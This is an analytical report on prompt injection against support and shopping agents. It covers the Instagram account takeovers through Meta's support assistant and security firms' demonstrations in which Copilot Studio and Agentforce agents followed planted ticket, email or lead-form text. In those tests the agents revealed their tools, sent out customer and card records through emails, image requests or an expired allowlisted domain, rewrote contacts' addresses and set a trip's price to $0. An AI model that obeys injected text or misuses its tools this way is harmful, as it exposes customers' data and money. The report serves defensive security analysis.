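# Prompt injection against customer-support and shopping agents: the public record

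## How text in a ticket or on a web page can redirect an agent

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend it to follow. The problem is most serious for agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them take actions such as looking up a record, sending an email or paying. Companies now use support agents to talk to customers or process their requests, and shoppers use shopping agents to search, compare or buy for them. Both kinds of agent have to read untrusted content, meaning anything an outsider could have written, such as a ticket, contact form, product page or review. Whoever writes that text can use it to try to steer the agent.

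### What the agents do and what they can reach

A support agent is useful largely because it can look up and change customers' orders. In training material for retailers, Salesforce, which sells such agents, describes them cancelling orders, changing shipping addresses or payment details, and arranging returns and exchanges. The retailer can set limits, such as referring cancellations above a certain dollar amount to a human representative. In another Salesforce example, a customer wants to know where an order is, and the agent asks for an email address, finds the order in live data and replies with a tracking link.

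Some support agents are used by a company's staff and have no direct contact with customers. Microsoft's *Use Service Agent in Customer Service (preview)* describes one that summarises cases and customer interactions for service representatives. It can also act on a case, for instance by adding notes. A customer's words could still reach this agent through the case file.

Shopping agents have only recently become able to pay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced in November that agents could pay through American Express, Mastercard and Visa without access to the card details, and that every purchase would go through a security check. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, but that OpenAI expects users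 to delegate more over time.

Few people use AI agents to shop yet. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions, and that AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. The small number of known losses may therefore reflect low use as much as good security. The agents also make many mistakes without being attacked, so a bad purchase is weak evidence of an attack. When Visa tested 22 agents on shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the attempts ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

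### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. That sequence contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of any retrieved page. The model then generates output by repeatedly predicting the next token. Its output can include an answer and tool calls, which are short structured messages that ordinary software executes.

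Developers use role markers to label each part of the input as system instructions, a user's message or the output of a tool, and they train the model to give these parts different weight. The operator outranks the user, and the model should treat text from a tool as information rather than as commands. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the text they label. The model tends to follow them because of its training, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

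In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts the two attacks. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something harmless, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the customer's entry so that the database engine can never interpret the entry as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection.

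Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection" based on this comparison. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had published examples of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, abandoning a translation task because of the text it was supposed to translate. In early 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker without direct access to the model plants text where the model is likely to retrieve it.

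In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how weak role markers are. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the markers governed how the model represents its input, the classifier should have put the probability of "user" near zero. Across four models, it put that probability between 76% and 88%. This suggests that models largely represent text that reads like a user's request as coming from the user, even when it is labelled as something else.

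The same measure predicted what agents did. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack success rate (the share of test runs in which the agent followed the injected instructions) was 2% where the planted request registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most. Ye and colleagues examined the internals of four mid-sized models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

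Whether a planted sentence works depends partly on how elaborate it is. In a separate experiment by Ye and colleagues, plain injections succeeded in at most 2% of runs on every model but one, where they succeeded in 26%. More elaborate injections succeeded in 56–70% of runs on all the models. The researchers think models have memorised familiar attacks without learning to tell sources apart. If they are right, a good score against known attacks is a poor guide to how an agent will fare against an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

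### A refund agent reads a ticket

A hypothetical lamp retailer uses an agent to handle support tickets that customers submit through a public web form. The retailer's written instructions to the agent include the refund policy, and the agent can look up order records and issue refunds of up to $200. In one ticket, the sender complains about a late delivery, then adds a passage addressed to the agent rather than the staff, asking for a full refund on an order that does not qualify.

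An employee tells the agent to clear the ticket queue. The software assembles the model's input from the retailer's instructions, a description of the tools, the employee's request, the ticket and the order record. This input also includes the added passage.

The model may well respond correctly, with a note that the order falls outside the policy. But a ticket is hard to treat only as information, because customers write tickets to ask for things, and an agent that ignored every request in them would be useless. If the model interprets the added passage as an instruction from someone entitled to give one, its most likely output may be a tool call with an order number and an amount. On another run, the same input might produce the harmless note instead.

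The refund tool is ordinary software that checks that the call comes from the agent's account, the order exists and the amount is below $200. The call passes all three checks, so the tool issues the refund. The tool never receives the ticket and cannot tell who prompted the refund. If the retailer had programmed the tool to compare each order with the refund policy, the same call would have failed, however the model had interpreted the ticket.

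### Injection, fake shops and missing checks

The ticket is a case of indirect injection, because the attacker placed the text in content that the agent reads while working for someone else, in this case the employee. If the customer had typed the same passage into a chat with the agent, it would have been direct injection, in which the attacker is the person talking to the agent. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, mention this distinction but don't use it afterwards. It matters for support and shopping agents because it often determines who is harmed. A customer who talks a sales agent into an absurd discount takes money from the company that deployed the agent, whereas text on a web page can make a shopper's agent act against the shopper.

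A fake shop is a website that imitates a real seller to steal money or card details, and it need not contain any prompt injection. In one test, an agent bought from a fake Walmart shop. An agent that does this is following its user's instructions but has misjudged the seller, as a person might. Training it to ignore planted instructions would not have prevented the purchase.

Such training would not repair a missing permission check either. If the lamp retailer's refund tool accepted any order number from any customer, someone could ask the agent to cancel a stranger's order, and the agent could comply without any trickery in the wording. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this risk for a furniture retailer's chatbot. They suggest conventional remedies, either requiring the customer's credentials before an action such as a return or blocking the model from other customers' data for the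 whole session. In the Salesforce dialogue, the agent asks only for an email address, which is rarely secret, although a real deployment might well run checks that the dialogue doesn't show.

A missing check can be hard to tell from direct injection because the public often sees only a conversation and its result. The Instagram account takeovers are one case where this question arises. One test is whether an honest, plainly worded request from the same person would have had the same effect. If so, the fault lies mainly in the permissions.

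### Borrowed authority and stolen data

Security engineers had a name for the refund agent's problem, the "confused deputy", long before companies deployed language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

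A confused deputy is a program whose authority is misused by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler drawing its authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to keep them apart. The refund agent has the same weakness because it uses the retailer's authority to pay when a customer requests a refund. Tymshare's engineers could modify the system so that the compiler declared which authority it was using. A language model has no comparably reliable way to do this, which is why David C calls such models "inherently confusable". The resulting advice is to judge an agent by its tools and assume that a successful injection could do as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to them. For purchases, one proposed answer is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a shopper authorised an agent to buy, which keeps evidence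 of the shopper's wishes outside the model.

When an attacker wants data instead of money, tools that look harmless individually can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read a planted request, fetch the private records and send them to the attacker. Support agents easily end up with this combination because they need customer records and customers' messages to do their work and often reply by email. Removing the email tool may not be enough, because data can also leave through a web request, an image that loads from an outside server or a link that a person clicks.

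Willison lists more than a dozen products in which this kind of attack had worked, and writes that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. That fix would not protect the lamp retailer, because an attacker there needs only a ticket form and a tool that moves money, and doesn't need private data or a way to send it out.

### Grades of evidence

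Public accounts of prompt injection put real thefts next to laboratory tests, often under similar headlines. Five grades help to separate them.

| Grade | What happened | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Real attackers caused a real loss or intrusion | That the harm occurred, though its technical cause may remain in dispute |
| Live payload | Someone found an injection on the public web | That somebody tried, whether or not any agent obeyed |
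| Demonstration on a live product | A researcher made a working product misbehave | That the product was vulnerable on that date and in that configuration |
| Demonstration on a replica | A researcher built a copy of a deployment and attacked the copy | That the design is vulnerable, though a company's own version may have further checks |
| Simulation | Researchers ran agents through repeated trials in an artificial setting | An attack success rate for those models, tasks and attacks |

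The table is ordered only roughly by strength of evidence. A live payload is evidence about attackers, but it reveals little about whether agents are vulnerable. Demonstrations are evidence of a vulnerability, though criminals may not be using it. Greshake and colleagues ran their demonstration on a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, while Ye and colleagues made their 1,000 attempts in a simulation.

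It is easy to mistake a live payload for a successful attack. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. Its March 2026 report, *Fooling AI Agents*, describes a page for a scam advertisement with hidden text aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. In a heading, Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but it also writes that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad-checking agent in actual use. The page shows that a scammer thought the attack was worth trying, but it counts only as a live payload until someone shows that a reviewing system obeyed it.

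## The Instagram support assistant and 20,225 accounts

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to use email addresses that did not belong to the accounts' owners. Meta said up to 20,225 people were affected. The cause is disputed. Many press reports said hackers had tricked the chatbot, while Meta blamed ordinary software that failed to compare two email addresses.

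### From launch to takeover

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced in December that the company was testing the assistant, at first only on Facebook. It also described a new account recovery process with "simpler verification", better recognition of a person's usual device and locations, and an optional selfie video as further proof of identity.

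Meta launched the assistant more widely in March 2026. Meta (2026) wrote that it could reset passwords and change profile settings on Facebook, and would later do so on Instagram. But the company had already begun offering it on both apps to people who could not log in, starting with "select cases in the US and Canada". This use was riskier because a support agent can normally rely on a customer's login as evidence of who is asking, whereas someone who is locked out has to prove their identity another way.

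*Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press description of a video of the attack that hackers circulated. In the video, the attacker disguised their location to match the account owner's, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to add a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a verification code to that address. After the attacker typed the code into the chat, the assistant displayed a button to reset the password.

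The code proved only that the attacker could read mail at an address they had supplied, and nothing in the exchange connected that address to the account's owner. According to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*, TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox shown in the video had received the code, so the video does not seem to have been staged.

Meta dates the abuse from 17 April to 31 May, the day it discovered the problem. Hackers may have known of the flaw earlier. Quartz (2026), citing the technology site 404 Media, reported that people had discussed it on Telegram as early as March. Both accounts could be true, since people can discuss a flaw for weeks before anyone uses it successfully, but Meta has not explained how it determined the start date.

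The method spread widely on Telegram on the last weekend of May. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images and messages briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. MacRumors (2026) also listed among those affected the cosmetics retailer Sephora, the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong and the developer Albert Renshaw, who owned the username @albert. Short usernames like @albert sell for high prices on a grey market, and the hackers claimed the ones they took were worth more than half a million dollars.

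The Obama White House account, the most famous of these, may not have been hacked through the support assistant. Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that the hacker had used the assistant, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

### What the 20,225 counts

Meta reported 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, reports 37 in Nebraska. According to the letter, Meta counted users if someone had reset their password through the tool, they had not turned on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone), and an unauthorised party had probably entered their account. Meta called the total an upper bound because some of these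 users may have been recovering their own accounts.

SecurityWeek applied the same caveat to the national filing's total. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), from the newsletter this week in security, gave the figure as "at least" 20,225, presenting Meta's maximum as a minimum. Still, the number is a maximum only for accounts that met Meta's criteria, and it would miss any account that attackers entered despite two-factor authentication. It also counts people rather than everything the attackers could reach. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) warned users that the intruders might have entered linked Facebook and Threads accounts too.

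It is also unclear where these people live. Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places them all in the United States, but the field on the Maine form is for the total number of people affected and isn't limited to the country. A worldwide total seems more likely, given the state figures. Maine and Nebraska have about 3.4 million inhabitants and 67 affected users between them, and the same rate across the United States would give fewer than 7,000. Two small states are a weak basis for an estimate, though, particularly if the attackers' favourite targets live in other states.

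Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at. They could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth.

### When Meta fixed it

Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone announced on Monday 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. In its letter four days later, Meta wrote that it had disabled the tool and removed the vulnerable code on 31 May, the day it identified the attacks. It said it had also cancelled the outstanding reset links and required the owners of affected accounts to authenticate before regaining access. But the letter said Meta would still have to repair the email check before relaunching the tool. Meta did not write that it had fixed the bug until its notice to users, dated 12 June. By "resolved", Stone seems to have meant that Meta had blocked the attacks but had not yet repaired the faulty check.

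It is less clear whether the route was closed by then. On Tuesday 2 June more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch. Android Authority reported that those complaining included Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, who had lost a five-letter username.

These reports have other possible explanations. Some owners may have noticed only on Tuesday that they had lost an account days earlier. Others may have mistaken Meta's clean-up for an attack, since Stone had said that some people would receive password reset notifications or face security questions when they logged in. People selling stolen usernames also have a reason to claim that a method still works. Further takeovers are possible, but no public evidence shows that anyone used the assistant to seize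 an account after 31 May.

### Whether two-factor authentication helped

According to Meta, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers who released the video also told their followers that the method failed against accounts that had it on. Their statement is fairly good evidence, because they had reason to exaggerate what they could do. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of two-factor authentication Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

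CPO Magazine, however, wrote that some victims believed the chatbot had bypassed two-factor authentication, and Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address allowed the attackers to complete it. Tangermann may have meant the code that the assistant emailed during recovery, which is not a second factor at login. The victims' claims are harder to dismiss, because Meta's total excludes accounts with two-factor authentication and so cannot be used to refute them. Two-factor authentication probably worked in most cases, and apparently nobody has publicly documented an exception.

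### Since June

Meta filed notices with several states and, according to the Maine listing, offered the victims no identity theft protection. By early December 2026, no one appears to have reported a lawsuit over the incident, a regulatory penalty or a relaunch of the tool.

### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

Reporters and security researchers mostly described the takeovers as deception of the assistant. Krebs on Security wrote that the Telegram instructions showed how to "trick" it. The article quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, who compared chatbots to human support staff whom a persuasive caller can talk into handing over an account. Aiden Sinnott, a researcher at the security company Sophos, called the attack a form of prompt injection, according to the AI vendor Arthur.

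Meta gave the attorneys general a very different explanation. "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended," the company wrote, but a bug in a separate code path kept the system from checking that the address the requester supplied matched the one on the account. The system therefore sent a reset link to the new address instead of rejecting the request.

An honest, plainly worded request would almost certainly have had the same effect, which suggests that a check was missing. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the message shown in one video was short and polite, named the account and the new address, and promised to pass on the code. It did not try to override the assistant's instructions, and a real owner who had changed email provider could have written much the same thing. The attacker lied about who was asking, but Meta had built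 the tool to handle this kind of request.

The evidence on the mechanism favours Meta. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that could give away an account in one step. Sinnott's label is defensible if prompt injection includes any message that leads a model to do something its operator would not have wanted. That definition would also cover every lie a customer tells a chatbot, and it would draw attention to the wording of the messages, which hardly mattered here.

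Meta's claim that the tool worked properly is less convincing. Earlier in the same letter, the company said the vulnerability was in "High Touch Support", its name for the AI-assisted recovery system. It then called that same system a "tool" when it said the tool had worked properly. A recovery tool that gives accounts to strangers has not worked properly for the accounts' owners. Meta's claim makes sense only if "tool" means the conversational part. In that case, Meta had designed a chatbot that would accept an address from anyone and relied on other software to catch wrong addresses.

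Nobody outside Meta has published the assistant's instructions or the code behind it, so part of the explanation relies on Meta's own account. For example, Meta may have instructed the model to refuse unfamiliar addresses. If so, the attackers' messages also got past that instruction, and persuasion was a contributing cause. The main finding would still hold, because a working check would have stopped the reset regardless of the model's response.

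The older idea of the confused deputy fits the case better than prompt injection does. The Decoder reports that the security blog The CyberSec Guru called the attack a textbook example of a confused deputy. Meta's system had the authority to reset any eligible account's password, and it did so for people who had no right to ask. Hardy's compiler, which contained no language model, failed in a similar way.

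### Where the check belongs

Schneier was more pessimistic. He expected that Meta had blocked this tactic, but argued that there are many others, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. He is probably right when the job is deciding who owns an account, because a model that judges identity from a conversation relies almost entirely on what the person types, which an impostor can make up.

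The software that issues the reset can make that decision instead of the model. It can compare the requested address with the one on file and refuse if they differ. This blocks any request for a new address, however it is worded, because the check doesn't depend on the conversation. Two-factor authentication seems to have protected people for the same reason, since the login system required the second factor regardless of what the attacker told the assistant.

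But some honest owners would fail the check too. Account recovery exists partly for people who have lost access to their old mailbox, and a strict match would lock them out for good. They need another proof of identity that an impostor can't easily fake. Location evidently wasn't good enough. The selfie video may not have been either, since The Decoder relays a claim by The CyberSec Guru that attackers fooled the automated identity check with AI-generated clips of the owners. A code sent to a phone number already on the account would be stronger, though some people will have lost their phone too.

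Human staff could handle the remaining cases. Goldin pointed out that they can also be deceived, but they could at least have helped the victims. Some victims told reporters they had found no way to reach a person at Meta. In its letter, Meta promised to verify email addresses against existing account information before any future reset. It did not explain how an owner who can no longer open the old mailbox would get back into the account.

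## Customer-service agents that gave away customer records

The Instagram attackers had to talk to Meta's assistant themselves, but researchers have shown that an outsider could extract customer records just by sending an email or filling in a web form that a company's agent reads. Most of the published tests used either Microsoft Copilot Studio, which lets people build agents without writing code, or Salesforce Agentforce, which does a similar job for companies that keep their customer records in Salesforce's customer relationship management (CRM) system.

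In all of these cases, security companies were demonstrating attacks on agents they had set up themselves. No public report appears to describe criminals stealing customer records this way.

### An inbox that anyone could write to

In October 2024, Microsoft published a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Clients emailed their requests to a shared inbox. The agent read each message, looked up the client's earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the background, all without an employee's involvement. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, built a simplified copy and attacked it, as Zenity Labs describes in its two-part 2025 account, *AgentFlayer*.

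The copy ran whenever an email arrived, regardless of the sender. It could read a file that matched each customer account with the employee responsible for it, search customer records in Salesforce and send emails. According to *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025), Zenity had connected it to a Salesforce test environment, so the attack exposed no real customers' records.

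The researchers then emailed the inbox as strangers. The agent answered their first email with the name of the staff file, and their second with a list of its tools, including an internal Copilot Studio search tool. The researchers used these names to write more precise requests. The agent emailed them the whole staff file, which had about ten rows, and then dozens of customer records, as many as fitted into one message. The test did not extract the company's entire CRM, as Zenity Labs described it, although an attacker could presumably have asked for another batch.

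Zenity reported the vulnerability in February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix two months later and paid Zenity a bounty of $8,000. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's testing suggested it was mainly a classifier, a program that scans incoming text for likely injections and blocks them. Zenity warned that a differently worded email could still get through. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, notes on its conference talks that August, Zenity explained that "fixed" meant only that the injection it had used no longer worked.

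Zenity has a commercial interest in alarming results, but Microsoft's confirmation and bounty are good evidence that the vulnerability was real. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) called the findings "sobering reading", though its author is generally suspicious of overhyped security research.

It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to Microsoft. Zenity claims in its technical account that agents are unsafe "even if you build them just right". But when promoting its own protection for Copilot Studio, it called the test agent "misconfigured", because anonymous outsiders could trigger an agent with privileged access. The second description fits the test better, though Microsoft had presented a similar design as an example for customers to follow. The researchers did not attack McKinsey's own agent, which may have had protections that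 the video did not show.

Zenity advised specifying exactly which addresses could trigger an agent. That suits an internal agent, but a customer-service inbox needs to accept mail from new customers. Restricting outgoing mail would have suited this agent better, because its job was to forward requests to colleagues and it had no need to write to outside addresses. If its email tool had delivered only within the company, the records would have stayed there even after a successful injection.

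Zenity also scanned for potential targets and found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the public internet. Mitchell reported that these agents "remain wide open" to similar injections, but the count doesn't establish that. *Pwn the Enterprise* gives no figure for how many of them Zenity tested, how many could read private records or how many could send anything out. The count would include an agent that only answered questions about opening hours. The figure is better evidence that attackers could easily find agents to try.

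### A travel agent and a $0 trip

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an agent that Tenable, another security company, built in Copilot Studio for an imaginary travel business. The agent could create, look up and change bookings in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company files, and read a price list for extras such as spa days. Tenable filled the bookings file with invented names and card details, and gave the agent restrictive instructions. The testers typed their requests into the agent's chat, so any injection was direct.

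The agent refused to list its tools at first but complied when the testers reworded the request. They then asked for three bookings by number and received the card details for each. Tenable had expected to prevent this by choosing a tool that fetched only one booking at a time, but the agent used the tool three times. Finally, the testers got the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, which worked because the tool for editing bookings could also edit prices.

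The card leak resulted largely from a missing permission check, although Tenable presents the test as prompt injection. The company wrote that the request for several bookings was straightforward and involved no tricks. A customer who mistyped a booking number could also have seen a stranger's card details. As with Meta's account recovery tool, the software never checked whether the person asking was entitled to what they requested.

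The free trip is a more mixed case, because Tenable did use an injection to change the price. But customers had no reason to edit the price, and a tool that could change only dates and guest numbers would have rejected the request. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* similarly attributed the problem to how the agent interpreted instructions and to its broad permissions, and found no fault in Copilot Studio's underlying code.

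This test is weak evidence about real travel companies. Tenable chose the permissions and put the card details in the same file as the bookings, and no airline or hotel had to honour the free trip. The test does show how an inexperienced builder could go wrong, because a tool that fetches one item can seem safer than it is. Tenable doesn't mention reporting the result to Microsoft, and there may have been nothing for Microsoft to patch.

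### Text that waits in a database

Many companies collect the details of potential customers, or "leads", through public forms. Salesforce's version, Web-to-Lead, lets website visitors or conference attendees enter their details and a message, which go straight into the company's CRM. In 2025 Noma Security, an Israeli startup that sells AI security, showed that such an entry could later redirect an Agentforce agent, a vulnerability it named ForcedLeak.

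*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how the data left the CRM. The researchers put instructions in a free-text field of the form, and Salesforce stored them with the rest of the entry. The text had no effect until someone in the role of an employee asked the agent to deal with the new lead. The agent then retrieved the entry and followed the planted instructions along with the employee's. It searched the CRM for information about leads and sent the results to Noma's server as part of a request for an image.

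Salesforce restricted such requests to approved web domains, which should have stopped the last step. But one of those domains had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Noma considered this lapse essential to the attack. Without it, the agent would still have followed a stranger's instructions, but the data could not have left by that route.

Capsule Security published two similar findings in April 2026. One, PipeLeak, also began with a public lead form and an employee who asked Agentforce to review an entry. According to longform.social, the agent retrieved lead records and emailed them to an outsider. It could send many records at once, so one form entry could expose many people.

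Capsule's other finding, ShareLeak, affected Copilot Studio agents that processed forms submitted through SharePoint. According to Microsoft's description, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces, an attacker without an account could view sensitive information over a network.

Zenity found another route through Web-to-Lead in 2026 and called it SalesBleed. The agent in this test could query the CRM and display links or images to its user. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that planted text led the agent to send out company names and deal sizes. Zenity wrote that an attacker could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical deployment includes accounts and contacts.

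Attackers may also want to change records. In August 2025, Zenity demonstrated this on Salesforce Einstein, an assistant for a company's own staff, using a public form that creates customer-service cases. When a sales representative asked Einstein about open cases, it replaced the email addresses of all the company's contacts with addresses the attacker had chosen. Employees' ordinary messages to customers would then have passed through the attacker's mail server, so the agent didn't need to send any data out itself. The attack worked only where the company had enabled a particular optional action.

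### Why the delay matters

In Tenable's test the attacker used the agent directly, but in the form attacks the user is an employee, and the agent has whatever access the employee's work requires. A company could therefore give its public chatbot almost no access and still lose records through an internal agent that customers can't reach. Making customers log in before they chat would not help, because the attacker never opens the chat. A form for new customers can hardly require a login, since they don't have accounts yet.

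The delay would also make an attack harder to investigate, because an entry might sit in the CRM for weeks before anyone asked an agent about it. By then, the logs might contain only a routine request from an employee and an authorised agent's reading of the records. To find the cause, investigators would have to connect that request with an old form entry from someone who had never logged in. Planted entries can also remain in the database after a vendor has fixed a vulnerability, and might work again if someone finds a new way to send data out. Noma advised companies to search existing leads for suspicious text.

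But the delay also makes the attacker's work harder. Zenity's researchers received replies from the email agent within seconds and could use each one to plan the next message. An attacker who submits a form gets no such feedback. They have to guess what an employee will ask and which tools the agent has, and they may never find out why an attempt failed. Noma listed the predictability of employees' questions among the causes of ForcedLeak. Guessing is probably easier with widely used products, because an attacker can rehearse on their own copy, as the researchers did.

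### Ratings, dates and what "fixed" meant

| Demonstration | Reported to the vendor | Fixed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's copy of the McKinsey agent (Copilot Studio) | 21 February 2025 | 24 April 2025 | Critical |
| Noma's ForcedLeak (Agentforce) | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 9.4 out of 10 |
| Capsule's ShareLeak (Copilot Studio) | 24 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 7.5 out of 10 |
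| Capsule's PipeLeak (Agentforce) | No date found | By April 2026 | No score found |
| Zenity's SalesBleed (Agentforce) | June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | No score found |

In the three cases with exact dates, the vendors took 42 to 62 days. The scores use CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities. They estimate how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be to carry out, so ForcedLeak's 9.4 is not a 94% success rate. None of the researchers seems to have published an attack success rate.

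The two scores also differ in authority. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that ForcedLeak's score was raised from 9.1 to 9.4. The score seems to come from Noma, since Salesforce's public replies don't include one. Salesforce announced its fix in an alert, but its *Security Advisories* list had no entry for ForcedLeak in October 2025.

ShareLeak has an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that Microsoft assigned the catalogue number and that the entry appeared on 22 January, a week after the reported patch. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same severity score of 7.5, which counts as high rather than critical.

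Claw Times claimed that Microsoft's patch for ShareLeak "didn't hold", but it may have confused the leak in Capsule's original test with a failure of the later patch. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) still listed an official fix in August, and longform.social reported that Microsoft had made the change internally and that users did not need to do anything.

Salesforce mostly responded by closing the routes data had left by. After ForcedLeak, it recovered the expired domain and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output. It described this as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", so it evidently expected some injections to succeed. The agent in PipeLeak sent the data by email instead. According to Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, Salesforce then said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation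 the default when agents send email.

In SalesBleed, the data got past the trusted-address control through the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Salesforce closed that gap too. Each fix seems to have worked against the attack that prompted it, but strangers could still put text where an agent with access to customer records would read it. Willison had noticed the same pattern among other vendors.

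Microsoft responded differently to Zenity's test, apparently by filtering the incoming text. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, has since described three ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for employees, through injections sent by email. The finding suggests that email remains a practical route for injections, but it doesn't show that the earlier fix failed, because that fix was for Copilot Studio, a separate product.

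Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Mitchell that hijacking an agent "is not a vulnerability you can fix". That is more persuasive as a claim about filters than as a claim that companies can't prevent the damage, which is too pessimistic. Narrower tools would have kept the injections from leading to a stolen staff file or a changed price.

### Vendor's fault or customer's configuration

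When Zenity reported the attack that replaced contacts' addresses, Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on it. It gave no date and closed the case. On 14 August 2025, shortly after Zenity presented the attack in public, Salesforce began requiring human confirmation before agents updated customers' contact details. It did not mention Zenity, but the change closely matches the demonstration.

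On 25 August, Salesforce extended the requirement to actions such as cancelling orders and resetting passwords. It changed only its own standard actions and recommended that customers add the same step to any sensitive actions they had built themselves, such as issuing refunds.

This division of responsibility is partly reasonable. Only the company that deploys an agent knows whether its customers should be able to change a price, so Microsoft could hardly have chosen the permissions for Tenable's imaginary travel business. But Salesforce was responsible for the expired domain, because it was on Salesforce's own list.

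Responsibility for default settings is harder to assign to either the vendor or the customer. Microsoft sells Copilot Studio as a product that people can use without programming, and many users will not know that a lookup tool can run several times or that an email tool can write to anyone. A vendor that invites such people to build agents should expect them to keep the default settings. Blaming the customer's configuration is therefore a weak excuse for an unsafe default, even when the customer did configure the agent badly.

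### Whether anyone has stolen records this way

The official assessments of ShareLeak found no sign of real attacks. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, knew of no exploitation. CISA also judged that an attacker could automate the attack. In August 2026, STAR Labs knew of no public exploit code and listed an estimated 1.4% chance that someone would exploit the flaw within 30 days. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio* classes Zenity's test on the McKinsey copy as an "exercise".

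The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, however, lists Capsule's findings as an AI incident in its database. The entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, classifies them this way because the vulnerabilities "were exploited in practice". An AI system generated that explanation and seems to have mistaken the researchers' tests for thefts. Incident counts based on such a database could therefore include demonstrations.

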